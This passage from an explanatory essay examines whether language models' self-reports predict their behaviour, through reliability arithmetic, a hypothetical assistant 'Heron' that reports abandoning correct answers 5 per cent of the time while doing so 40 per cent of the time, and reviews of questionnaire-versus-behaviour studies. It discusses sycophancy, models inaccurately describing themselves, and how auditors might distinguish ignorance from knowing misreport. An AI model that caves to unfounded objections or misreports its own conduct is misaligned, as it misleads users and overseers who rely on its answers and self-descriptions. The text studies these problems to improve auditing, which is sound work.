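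Noise affects the two measures differently. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences and not from random error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add to the spread of each measure without adding to what the two have in common. The correlation between them therefore shrinks, by an amount that the attenuation formula gives:

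observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of report × reliability of behaviour)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.48, or about 0.35. A researcher who knows both reliabilities can work backwards from 0.35 to 0.5. This correction depends on the errors being independent, which is doubtful when the report and the test share a conversation, because chance wording early on can push both in the same direction.

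A perfect predictor would have a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1. Only noise in the behavioural test would then limit its score, so the noise ceiling is the square root of that test's reliability. A reliability of 0.8 gives a ceiling of 0.89.

A small test puts a low ceiling on the score a model can be expected to reach. Suppose a model's true rates of giving in to objections vary between academic subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 30 per cent. With 20 objections per subject, sampling error also has a standard deviation of about 10 points. The reliability is then about 0.5 and the ceiling about 0.7, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge could not be expected to score much higher. With 200 objections per subject, the ceiling rises to 0.95. Blandfort and Pawar exclude any combination of model and test whose reliability is below 0.5. They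 also lose nine combinations in which the model never misbehaved, because rates that are all zero can't be ranked.

Unreliable measurement explains a gap between reported and observed rates much less well than it explains a low correlation. Random error pulls a correlation towards zero, but it doesn't push a rate consistently in one direction, and its effect on the rate averages out in a large enough sample.

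### A worked example

Suppose an auditor is testing a second imaginary assistant, Heron. In each of 50 fresh sessions, the auditor asks Heron how many times out of 100 it would abandon a correct answer if the user objected without giving a reason. Heron's estimates average 5, with a standard deviation of 4. The auditor then objects, without giving a reason, to 200 of Heron's correct answers, each in its own session, and Heron abandons 80 of them.

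The measured rate is 80/200, or 40 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, or about 33 to 47 per cent. The average report is 5 per cent, with a standard error of only 0.6 points. The divergence is therefore 5 − 40 = −35 points, with an interval from about −42 to −28. If Heron's true rate were 5 per cent, it would abandon about 10 answers out of 200, give or take about 3, and 80 would be all but impossible.

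This calculation treats the 200 trials as independent. If the questions come from ten subjects, with 20 questions in each, Heron's reactions may be alike within a subject, and the trials would then contain less information than 200 independent ones. With a modest within-subject correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 69 independent trials, and the interval for the measured rate widens to between 28 and 52 per cent, which is still far above 5 per cent.

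Five explanations are worth considering. Each needs a further test, and the later tests are only worth running once the probes match.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that would favour it | Genuine conflict, lenient reading | Genuine conflict, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched questions | Ask again with the test's system prompt and the exact words of the objection | Heron's estimate rises to about 40 | No | No |
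| Noise | Repeat both halves with new questions | The gap mostly disappears | No | No |
| No stable disposition | Vary trivial details of the objection | The rate swings widely | No | No |
| Lack of self-knowledge | Ask for decisions that depend on the rate | The decisions also imply about 5 | Yes | No |
| Knowing misreport | Ask for the same decisions, and vary the reward for looking good | The decisions imply about 40, and the stated rate falls when looking good pays | Yes | Yes |

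The interval accounts for ordinary sampling noise, though a repeat is useful in case the original 200 questions were unusual. A mismatch between the question the auditor meant and the one Heron answered is harder to rule out. Blandfort and Pawar found that models often treat "would you" as a request for a policy. In their wording experiment, 72 per cent of the answers to such questions were exactly zero, against 49 per cent when the question was about capable AI agents in general. A person who says "I would never read my daughter's diary" is likewise stating a rule rather than forecasting a frequency. The auditor can reduce the ambiguity by asking Heron to forecast how many of its next 200 replies to such objections will differ from its original answers.

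To check stability, the auditor can divide the 200 trials equally among four wordings of the same bare objection, such as "I don't think that's right" and "Are you sure? I think that's wrong." If Heron gives in 19, 21, 22 and 18 times out of 50, one rate describes all four. If it gives in 2, 10, 28 and 40 times, the overall rate is still 40 per cent, but it averages four very different rates, and Heron's estimate of 5 is about right for the first wording. The auditor could then ask Heron about each wording separately. If the rate still varied widely with changes as small as a comma, Heron would have no disposition at this level of description for a self-report to match. Its confident "5" would still be a bad answer, because no single number applied, but it would not contradict a stable tendency.

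Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether behaviour was stable by comparing sessions in which the model had just answered a questionnaire with sessions in which it had not. They varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and checked whether settings that produced more of a behaviour in one kind of session also did so in the other. The correlation was .98 for a test of implicit bias, but −.02 for sycophancy, measured by whether models went along with other people's wrong answers. A correlation near zero could also arise if a model gave in equally often at every setting, because there would be no differences to reproduce. However, several models had strongly negative correlations, as low as −.96, which a constant rate can't explain, so their sycophancy depended heavily on what was already in the conversation.

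Lack of self-knowledge and knowing misreport are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both predict a stable, matched gap. The auditor needs a task in which Heron would use the true rate at which it abandons correct answers, if it knew that rate. For example, Heron could advise a law firm on whether to have a person check each case in which a user disputes one of Heron's correct answers. If a check loses 1 point and an abandoned answer loses 5, checking is worthwhile when the rate exceeds 20 per cent. By varying these penalties, the auditor can find the rate at which Heron's advice changes. The auditor should also ask Heron for the same advice about another assistant whose rate is given as 40 per cent, to make sure that Heron can do the arithmetic.

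If Heron's advice to the firm assumes that it gives in 5 per cent of the time, it probably lacks information about its actual rate. If the advice assumes 40 per cent while Heron still tells users 5 per cent, the discrepancy needs explaining. Even then, the advice might come from general knowledge that chat assistants give in easily, so the auditor would need to ask Heron the same question about assistants in general.

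Blandfort and Pawar used a different method to separate ignorance from concealment, adapted from a survey technique for embarrassing questions. The model is given a list of behaviours and gives only the number it would show. Comparing the totals with and without the sensitive item gives an estimate of how often the model would show it, and no single answer is an admission. In six smaller models and four tests, these estimates had no correlation with behaviour (.00, with an interval from −.09 to .10). If the models had been hiding accurate knowledge out of something like embarrassment, the technique should have revealed some of it, so the result favours ignorance. However, a model determined to mislead could also give misleading totals, and Blandfort and Pawar accept that their experiments cannot fully rule out strategic misreporting.

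The table's last two columns depend on what "genuine conflict" means. On the lenient reading, it is any divergence that remains once the probes match and the auditor has ruled out noise and unstable behaviour. On the strict reading, the model must also have the correct rate available and report a different one. The lenient reading is the better default, because someone deciding whether to rely on Heron's "5" needs to know that the figure is wrong, whether or not Heron had the correct rate available. Accusing a model of deception requires the strict reading and much more evidence.

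### What a dissociation can show

Researchers often also change something about the model to see whether its self-report and behaviour change together. If training halves the rate at which a model gives in but does not change its self-report, the two have dissociated. This does not by itself show that separate mechanisms produce them.

Neuropsychologists have argued about this inference for decades. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes the patient HM, who after brain surgery could repeat a string of digits normally but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This is a single dissociation, in which one ability is impaired and the other isn't. It may just mean that long-term memory is more demanding. Similarly, we don't need to assume separate reading systems to explain why a patient can read common words but not rare ones, since rare words are harder. Another patient,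 KF, had the opposite pattern to HM. He could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. Together the two patients form a double dissociation. Difficulty alone no longer looks like a good explanation, because neither task can be the harder one for both patients.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that even a double dissociation can come from a single process. They also rejected the assumption that an experimental change affects only one process at a time. That assumption is especially doubtful for fine-tuning, which can adjust a great many of a model's parameters at once. Invented results for Heron show how one process could produce both patterns.

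| Version of Heron | Gives in, per 100 | Says it would give in, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 5 |
| After training to resist pushback | 15 | 5 |
| With a prompt urging humility | 40 | 30 |
| With a prompt calling it steadfast | 60 | 2 |

The training changes only the behaviour and the prompt urging humility changes only the report, so the first three rows form a double dissociation. But a single hidden quantity, such as Heron's readiness to defer, could produce all three rows without either measure falling as that quantity rises. This readiness might be low after the training, moderate in the original and high with the humility prompt. Between low and moderate, Heron would give in more often but still describe itself as firm. Between moderate and high, it would begin to describe itself as deferential but would not give in more often, because it already gives in on every answer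 that it holds weakly.

The fourth row does not fit this account. Compared with the original, Heron gives in more often and reports doing so less. Between the second and third rows, the behaviour and the report both rise. Dunn and Kirsner call this combination a reversed association: two measures move in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. No single hidden quantity can produce this pattern if each measure consistently rises or consistently falls with it. If a researcher already knows that both measures rise with the hidden quantity, the comparison in which they move in opposite directions is enough to rule out a single quantity.

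That condition is a strong one for self-reports. A model that gives in slightly too often might admit it, while more training of the same kind might also teach it to deny ever giving in. The reported tendency would then rise and then fall as a single quantity increased, so a reversed association would not show how many processes were involved.

A reversed association between two measures does not show that the processes behind them are independent. Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* gives a counter-example in which a task score is the sum of two processes, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p*₂ always equals −*p*₁². The score is therefore *p*₁ − *p*₁², which rises until *p*₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. This score and a second measure that only rises can show a reversed association, even though *p*₁ completely determines *p*₂. A model's self-report and behaviour could likewise diverge while depending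 on the same underlying state.

Despite these objections, Davies treats dissociations as ordinary evidence, which supports the theory that best explains it but doesn't logically prove any theory. So for language models, a dissociation counts for more when the researcher has tested several strengths of the same change, has shown that neither measure is stuck at zero or at its maximum, and has said what a single-process account would predict.

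### Whether there is a fact about what the model believes

The strict reading assumes that Heron either knows its true rate or doesn't. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, gives a reason to doubt that such questions always have an answer. He imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet her Black students never look bright to her, an insightful comment from one of them surprises her more than it should, and her grading shows the same bias. She may even know about this bias. Whether she believes that the races are equally intelligent may have no yes-or-no answer.

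Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that Juliet believes in equality or that she doesn't. On his account, believing something means having a cluster of dispositions, including dispositions to say it, reason from it, act on it and be surprised if it turns out false. Juliet has some of these and lacks others, so she is in between believing and not believing. Similarly, a woman who is scrupulous about everything except her dating life is in between being honest and not being honest. A simple answer may be enough for a particular purpose. Someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can be told that she believes in equality, while a Black student deciding whether to take her class can reasonably be told that she doesn't. A full description would have to list which dispositions she has and when they show.

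Other philosophers want a definite answer about what Juliet believes. Some hold that belief follows considered judgment and that the rest is habit. Schwitzgebel replies that the mind has no clear line between the two, because habits often respond to evidence and considered judgments often don't. Others hold that her conduct shows what she really believes, but this leaves out everything she would conclude on reflection. Schwitzgebel also argues that saying she believes both things at once only confuses a description that was already clear.

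Heron's case differs from Juliet's because giving in to a user isn't part of believing that one gives in. Juliet's treatment of students, by contrast, is part of what it would be for her to believe, or not believe, in their intelligence. A timid man who thinks he is brave has a false belief about himself, and he keeps it even though each time he runs away is evidence against it. Heron could likewise have a determinate belief that it gives in 5 per cent of the time while giving in 40 per cent of the time. The dispositions that bear on this belief are Heron's forecasts and its advice to the law firm.

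Schwitzgebel's argument has more force when a model professes a value. Caring about honesty consists partly in acting honestly, so if an assistant says it cares about honesty but misleads users whenever honesty is awkward, "in between" may be the most accurate description. The argument can also blur the distinction between ignorance and knowing misreport. Suppose Heron advises the law firm as though its rate were 40 per cent, bets as though it were 15, and says 5. There may then be no fact about whether it knows the true rate, and so none about whether it is knowingly misreporting it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that, on a dispositional account, deciding whether an AI agent has beliefs means checking all its behavioural dispositions, and a few hundred objections cover only a small part of them. But whatever Heron believes, the rate it reports is still 35 points below its actual rate.

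Experiments can partly show how often models are divided in this way. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they collected three statements of probability and thirteen decisions. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could account for all sixteen answers. For the most capable models, the number inferred from the statements predicted the decisions well, and the number inferred from the decisions predicted the statements well. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers per case made no detectable improvement. It should have helped if the models' statements and decisions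 came from separate sources, as Juliet's seem to.

This is good evidence that capable models' words and choices about such cases usually reflect a single estimate. It is weaker evidence about self-reports, because the questions were about patients, players and experiments rather than the model itself, and developers have more reason to train stock answers about the assistant than about those topics. Every decision was also a short reply to an explicit question, whereas Juliet's bias shows when nobody is asking her about race. The equivalent for a model would be how it behaves during a long task.

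Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's estimates depend on the conversation. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. This fits the view Rowbottom defends in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* that a person's confidence changes with context and no lasting state lies between belief and disbelief. Schwitzgebel objects that this view leaves nothing to say about Juliet's overall attitude while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. The objection is less troubling for a model, because an auditor can describe Heron's overall attitude by the spread of its answers across a stated range of conversations, without knowing what it believes between them.

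## Questionnaires compared with behaviour

In most published comparisons, researchers give a model a questionnaire, turn its answers into a score, and check whether higher scores go with more of some behaviour. The auditor instead asked Heron for a rate. How closely the questionnaire matches the behavioural test varies a great deal. In the loosest matches, researchers compare a model's answers to a personality inventory written for people with its behaviour on a few tasks from psychology laboratories.

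### Broad traits and single tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave two questionnaires designed for humans to 12 models, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One, the Big Five Inventory, scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the other scores self-regulation, or control over one's own conduct. The same models then did tasks that measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped word associations, overconfidence, consistency of stated confidence, and sycophancy. The sycophancy task measured whether a model switched its yes-or-no answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a remark from the user that the opposite answer was more ethical.

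Han and colleagues gave each model the questionnaires and behavioural tasks 27 times, under three system prompts and three temperatures. They tested whether a model's trait scores predicted its behaviour across these runs, and whether the direction was the one expected from research on people, such as extraverts taking more risks. About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the expected direction, close to the 50 per cent that chance would give. Across all links, including those that weren't significant, only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, with 82 per cent in the expected direction.

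The 52 per cent figure measures how human-like the links are, which is slightly different from whether self-reports predict behaviour. If a model reliably took fewer risks in the runs where it called itself more extraverted, its answers would predict its behaviour, but Han and colleagues would count the link as misaligned. The 24 per cent figure is more relevant to prediction. It is higher than chance alone should produce, although the runs share a few prompts and so are not independent. The runs also differed little in ways likely to change the scores. The system prompts were an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions", and Han and colleagues find that instruction training makes most trait scores steadier. A model could describe its average behaviour correctly and still show no link across runs like these.

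The card game shows how little a broad trait and a single task may have in common. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards. Good cards win points, a bad card loses points and ends the game, and the model says in advance how many cards it will turn over. A higher number counts as more risk-taking. But the prompt also tells the model to maximise its points, which makes the choice largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that one card is bad and costs 250 points, while each good card wins 10. After *n* good cards, the expected gain from the next one is

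[10(31 − *n*) − 250] / (32 − *n*)

This is positive up to the sixth card and zero for the seventh. A timid model and a reckless one should both stop at six or seven cards if they follow the instruction, and a model that answers 20 may simply have made an arithmetic mistake.

By the correspondence rule, the questionnaire and the game match in subject, because the same model answered both under the same settings, but they differ in action, context and scale. Even in people, self-reported willingness to take risks correlates only weakly with behaviour in laboratory games. For sycophancy, the link between trait and task is even less direct. Han and colleagues expected more self-regulation to go with more sycophancy, reasoning that flattering people effectively takes self-control. A model's failure to show that pattern is very weak evidence about whether it can accurately report how it reacts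 to a user who disagrees.

Han and colleagues also told models to play an agreeable character or a disciplined one. Questionnaire scores moved strongly in the intended direction, but the agreeable persona had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy, and the disciplined persona had no significant effect on the card game. This dissociation is unsurprising. The persona prompts used words such as "agreeable" and "cooperative", and the inventory covers nearly the same qualities, so a model could raise its score by repeating its instructions. It is much less obvious whether a compassionate character should abandon its view of a moral dilemma.

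### Questions written for language models

These results might mean that models describe themselves inaccurately, or only that human personality traits are a poor way to describe models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether the gap would remain with a questionnaire designed for models. Its 300 items are about things that chat assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Most are statements to rate from 1 to 5, for instance "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Contreras gave every item to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times per model in fresh sessions, and used the patterns in the answers to group 100 of the statements into five scales. The scores were very stable, with a correlation of .965 or higher between the first 15 runs and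 the last 15 on every scale.

For the behavioural half, the models answered 20 everyday requests five times each, producing 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the same five qualities, and three AI judges rated all of them. The noise ceiling in the table allows for error in both the self-reports and the human ratings.

| Scale | Self-report and people | Ceiling | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
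|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .68 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .55 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .78 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .70 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .56 | .20 | .53 |
| **Mean** | **.09** | | **.13** | **.51** |

The average correlation between the models' self-reports and people's ratings of them was only .09, with a 95 per cent interval from −.07 to .18. Guardedness is the most informative quality to compare, because people rated it more reliably than any other and the AI judges largely agreed with them. The models clearly differ in how guarded they are, but their self-reports don't reflect the differences. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

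Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is about 71 per cent of the ceiling, and the models that called themselves wordier also tended to get higher ratings within single requests. But the estimate is rough, with an interval from −.18 to .70, and Contreras calculates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also did not predict the number of words in a reply (.12). It seems to track whether readers notice unrequested extras such as preambles and offers of more help.

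This study comes closer to matching the action than Han and colleagues did, since the statements describe behaviour that could appear in the replies. It matches the range of situations less closely. A general statement needs a broad test, as Fishbein and Ajzen's 100 religious behaviours showed, and 20 requests are better than one card game. But only four requests targeted each quality, and a model has little chance to show caution when someone asks for a restaurant recommendation. The correlation with self-report rose to .35 on the four requests aimed at guardedness and fell to −.42 on the four aimed at responsiveness. Contreras treats both figures only as hypotheses, because each rests on a handful of ratings per model. Every model scored below 2 out of 5 on deference, which left little difference between them to predict.

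The questionnaire also included 60 short scenarios in which the model picked the reply it would be most likely to give. Statements and scenarios about the same tendencies ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. A model's self-report can therefore change with the format of the question, which may explain some of the gap between self-report and behaviour. Scoring errors can also affect the comparison. An earlier version of the analysis failed to reverse-score some items, and correcting this removed a positive correlation for guardedness but didn't change the overall conclusion.

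### Why agreement with AI judges is weak support

Models' self-reports of their responsiveness correlated .53 with AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. A researcher who had used only AI judges would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well.

The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of them rated a model from its own developer. This prevents judges from favouring their own developer's models, but it doesn't make them independent of the models they rate. Contreras suggests that similar training may have given judges and models a shared standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model that had learned this standard well would describe itself as responsive and write in a way the judges rate as responsive, whether or not human readers agreed. Its self-report would then match its ratings because both reflected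 the shared standard.

The usual safeguards don't remove this problem. Averaging the ratings of several judges reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share. Contreras also adjusted for length, formatting and exclamation marks, and the correlation between self-report and judges did not fall. The judges' bias was easier to see on verbosity, where their ratings correlated strongly with word count (.87) and people's ratings only moderately (.44).

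The evidence for a shared standard is thin. The difference between .53 and .18 was narrowly significant (*p* = .04), in one of five possible tests, with no correction for multiple testing. If self-reports, judges and people were all responding to a single quality, the correlation of .18 should have been at least about .3, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. Either way, judges agreed well with people about guardedness and poorly about deference, so researchers need to check judges against people separately for each quality before using them to validate a self-report.

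### Statements turned into situations

None of Contreras's statements had a test of its own. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* built its tests from the questionnaire statements themselves. The researchers reworded 155 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as advice an assistant might give, and had a model write 16 dilemmas for each, with one action that follows the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked each dilemma, and 2,262 passed. To see whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8 to 87 per cent.

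They then asked 25 models to rate the statements from 1 to 7 and to advise a user in each dilemma, 20 times. Another group of people, ten per dilemma, chose the action they thought preferable.

These human choices serve as a control, because a situation can override a general tendency. Someone who recommends seeing a quarrel from the other person's side can still advise against it when the other person's view is harmful. If nearly everyone would make the same exception, the mismatch doesn't count. The instructions for writing the dilemmas sometimes called for such cases, in which the action opposed to the statement was clearly better. The main comparison therefore uses only dilemmas on which fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed. Without this restriction, self-report and advice were even less closely related, which is expected if some mismatches were legitimate exceptions.

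Self-reports and behaviour still differed after the restriction. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with following it more often, and for some traits it went with following it less often.

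The control also discards some of the strongest evidence of mismatch. In one dilemma, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone on the human panel preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. Human consensus doesn't explain this mismatch, because the panel agreed with the cautious policy in Grok 4's self-report, not with an exception to it. In Campbell's terms, Grok 4 failed an easy test. A finer control would count mismatches in such cases but give little weight to matches, since a model could match by following convention.

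The questionnaire and the behavioural test match well in subject and action, because both concern what the assistant advises. Their scales differ, however. A low self-rating for impulsiveness is not a prediction of how often the model will recommend the impulsive option, which is often defensible in dilemmas that divide people. Comparisons of rank avoid this problem, so they are stronger evidence. The contexts also differ, because the behavioural prompt required exactly one recommendation in at most two sentences. Without that requirement, models tended to answer that both options were possible. A model that says it advises thinking before acting may do so in its ordinary, hedged replies, which the test excluded.

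### The same options for question and test

The closest match so far is *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which observed 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. The models worked as agents that could search the web, run code and ask a simulated user questions. An AI judge labelled each transcript on 23 behavioural axes. One axis records whether the agent asks the user questions before its first substantive answer, after it, both or never. The judge chose the same label as most human annotators in 83.5 per cent of the cases used to check it.

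Fourteen of the models then answered one multiple-choice question per axis. They answered each question ten times, with the options in varying order. The options restated the judge's labels, so the models could choose any behaviour the test could record. The instructions were to report what the model usually does, not what an ideal assistant should do.

On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most frequent behaviour on 50.9 per cent of the axes. Random answers would have matched on 33.3 per cent. Scores ranged from 34.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Larger models did not consistently score higher. In the Qwen 3.7 family, Flash, the smallest of the three models, scored highest.

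Unstable behaviour does not explain the mismatches well. Song and colleagues built a profile of a model from half the tasks and compared it with profiles of all the models from the other half. The closest match was the same model about 90 per cent of the time, so the models behaved consistently enough to be identified, even though they often reported behaving differently.

| Behaviour | Share of self-reports choosing it | How often it occurred |
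|---|---|---|
| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 43% |
| Admits its own mistake when revising | 96% | 23% |
| Asks the user questions before and after its first answer | 91% | 16% |
| Shows no check of its first result | 76% | 60% |
| Applies the user's requirements inconsistently | 68% | 27% |

The figures for admitting mistakes and handling conflicts suggest that models describe a good assistant despite the instructions. But a bias towards desirable answers would not lead a model to say that it applies requirements inconsistently, so Song and colleagues do not claim that models have such a bias in general.

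Even the correct answers may reflect little self-knowledge. Song and colleagues compared each model's self-report with the behaviour of the other 13 models and found a match on 48.7 per cent of the axes, almost as many as when they compared it with the model's own behaviour. As with Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, a general idea of how assistants behave would produce nearly the same score. Claude Opus 5 stands out because its answers matched its own behaviour on 56.5 per cent of the axes and other models' behaviour on 31.8 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched the other models' behaviour better than its own. With only 23 questions per model, some differences in both directions should arise by chance, so the Opus 5 result justifies further testing but is not yet evidence of privileged access.

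Song and colleagues also measured how far the spread of a model's ten answers overlapped with the spread of its behaviour, and the models look worse on this score. The average overlap was .48, while random answers would have reached .58. But a model can report its usual behaviour correctly and still score low on this measure. Suppose that an agent admits its mistakes in 60 per cent of revisions. Asked for its usual behaviour, it should choose "admits" every time, but ten identical answers overlap only partly with behaviour that is split 60 to 40. Because the question asked for the most common behaviour, it is fairer to check whether the model's most common answer matches it.

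The self-reports and the behaviour still came from different contexts. The models answered a questionnaire under a system prompt written for it, but their behaviour was observed in long exchanges with tools and a user who pushed for revisions. The phrase "open-ended agent tasks" also covers far more than these 86. The most common answer about web searches was that the model makes none, which was true of about 48 per cent of the observed transcripts. That answer might describe the same models better in other settings.

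### What closer matching has ruled out

These studies make several simple explanations for the gap between self-reports and behaviour less plausible. Human trait names can't be the only cause, because the gap persists when the statements are about disclaimers and refusals. A lack of relevant situations can't be the only cause either, because the gap persists when every statement has its own dilemmas. Missing answer options don't explain the errors in *AGENTHABIT*, and random noise doesn't explain those in Contreras's study, where the scores were stable and the correlations stayed low after correction. However, no single study has ruled out all of these explanations, and each leaves some difference in scale or setting between the self-reports and the behaviour.

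The four results cannot be used to judge whether the gap shrinks as the match improves, because the studies used different models, behaviours and measures. A correlation of .09 cannot be compared directly with an agreement rate of 50.9 per cent. An equivalent of Davidson and Jaccard's study would keep the models and the behavioural test the same while changing the question from one about a broad trait to one about the exact act. Kocielnik and colleagues have taken a step in this direction by asking about specific intentions.

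This kind of evidence is most useful for judging whether someone can choose between models by asking them to describe themselves. For most of the traits tested, they can't. A buyer who wants a cautious assistant would learn more from a sample of a model's replies than from the model's description of its own caution. With about 25 models, many from the same developers, moderate correlations between self-reports and behaviour are still possible on particular scales, perhaps including verbosity.

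The studies cannot establish the kind of genuine conflict that the auditor looked for in Heron. None of the researchers asked a model to predict how often it would do a specified thing in specified situations, so most of the mismatches involve an answer that was never a prediction of what was measured. A correlation also cannot show whether a model lacks self-knowledge or gives a stock answer to anything that looks like a survey. To find out, researchers have to change the question, or the session in which they ask it, and see whether the self-report moves closer to the behaviour.

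## Experiments that vary the question, the session and the answer options

Kocielnik and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Han's, gave 11 models four behavioural tasks. They compared a specific questionnaire with a broad one, a shared session with separate sessions, and ordinary settings with assigned personas. Each comparison changed only one of these features, so it gives an idea of how much of the gap between self-report and behaviour came from the experimental design.

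### Asking about the act instead of the trait

The broad questionnaire was the Big Five Inventory. The specific one followed Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which treats a person's intention to do something as the closest predictor of whether they do it. For each task, Kocielnik and colleagues wrote 13 statements about a particular strategy. Before a card game, for example, the model rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it intended to follow a loss-averse strategy over the next 20 rounds and how sensible that would be. In other runs, the statements were about a gain-seeking strategy instead.

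The other three tasks also had pairs of policies. For sycophancy, the model judged moral dilemmas, here 52 of them, before and after the user suggested the opposite answer, as in Han's study. The policies were to judge independently or to defer to the user when uncertain. For what the researchers call honesty, the model answered 30 factual questions and rated its confidence in each answer twice. The policies were to keep confidence calibrated or to keep it stable. For implicit bias, the model assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two groups, such as Black and White. The policies were to sort without bias or to sort quickly and intuitively.

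For the specific questionnaire, the researchers scored behaviour by how closely it fitted the policy named in the statements. A positive correlation therefore means that stronger endorsement of a policy went with behaviour closer to that policy. The researchers calculated correlations within each model, then averaged them across models.

| Task | Specific questions, same session | Specific questions, separate sessions | Strongest broad trait, same session |
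|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .07 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .06 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .06 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.09 |

In a shared session, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of .40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, which Kocielnik and colleagues call volitional because a participant can carry out the policy deliberately. Research on people has found correlations in this range between intentions and behaviour. The broad traits correlated significantly with behaviour in only three of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, and only one of those correlations was in the expected direction. Unreliable questionnaire scores don't explain why the traits predicted so little, because with personas, answers to the items on each Big Five scale were about as consistent with one another as they are in human samples.

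This supports the correspondence rule, but the specific questionnaire also had the advantage of naming a way to behave. Half the runs named one way and half named another, which could have shifted both the ratings and the behaviour between two policies. The Big Five statements offered no such pair of policies. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and defend it by saying that specificity is what they were testing. But their design doesn't separate the effect of asking a specific question from the effect of suggesting a course of action.

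In the researchers' further analysis, the results on every task except the card game form two clusters, one for each policy, and the overall correlation mostly reflects the gap between them. They also paired runs that differed only in the policy named, and checked whether a larger difference in endorsement went with a larger difference in behaviour. It did for the card game (a correlation of .46) but not for sycophancy (−.02). On the sycophancy task, naming a policy changed how often models gave in to the user, but the strength of a model's endorsement did not predict the size of the change.

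### Moving the questionnaire to another session

Models switched to the user's answer in about 0 per cent of the dilemmas when they had just rated statements about independent judgement, in 43 per cent when they had just rated statements about deferring, and in 55 per cent when the conversation contained no questionnaire. Three models, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, hardly ever deferred when the questionnaire and the dilemmas shared a session, but deferred in 75 to 100 per cent of dilemmas when the two were in separate sessions. An auditor who ran both in one conversation could record almost no sycophancy in a model that defers to most users.

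Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two explanations for a correlation between self-reports and behaviour in the same session. One is priming, in which the questionnaire and the model's answers are still in the context window and influence what the model does next. The other is a shared cause, in which some stable result of training produces both the self-report and the behaviour. Moving the self-report to a different conversation should remove the correlation if it depends on priming, but not if there is a shared cause.

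For sycophancy the link disappeared because the behaviour changed between sessions, as the earlier stability check showed. The self-reports stayed fairly similar (a correlation of .59). The researchers also compared how far a change of policy moved the ratings and the behaviour, both in standard deviations. On sycophancy the behaviour moved about eight times as far as the ratings, and on implicit bias the ratings moved about four times as far as the behaviour. Across all four tasks, the more the ratings moved relative to the behaviour, the stronger the link was in separate sessions, whether it was positive or negative. With only four tasks, though, this order would occur by chance one time in 24.

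Even a questionnaire that never mentions the task can influence behaviour. After answering the Big Five Inventory, models deferred in 17 per cent of dilemmas, compared with 55 per cent without it, and turned over an average of 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. The Big Five statements don't recommend independence or risk, so it is unclear why they had these effects. An auditor can't prevent this influence in a shared session just by choosing vaguer questions.

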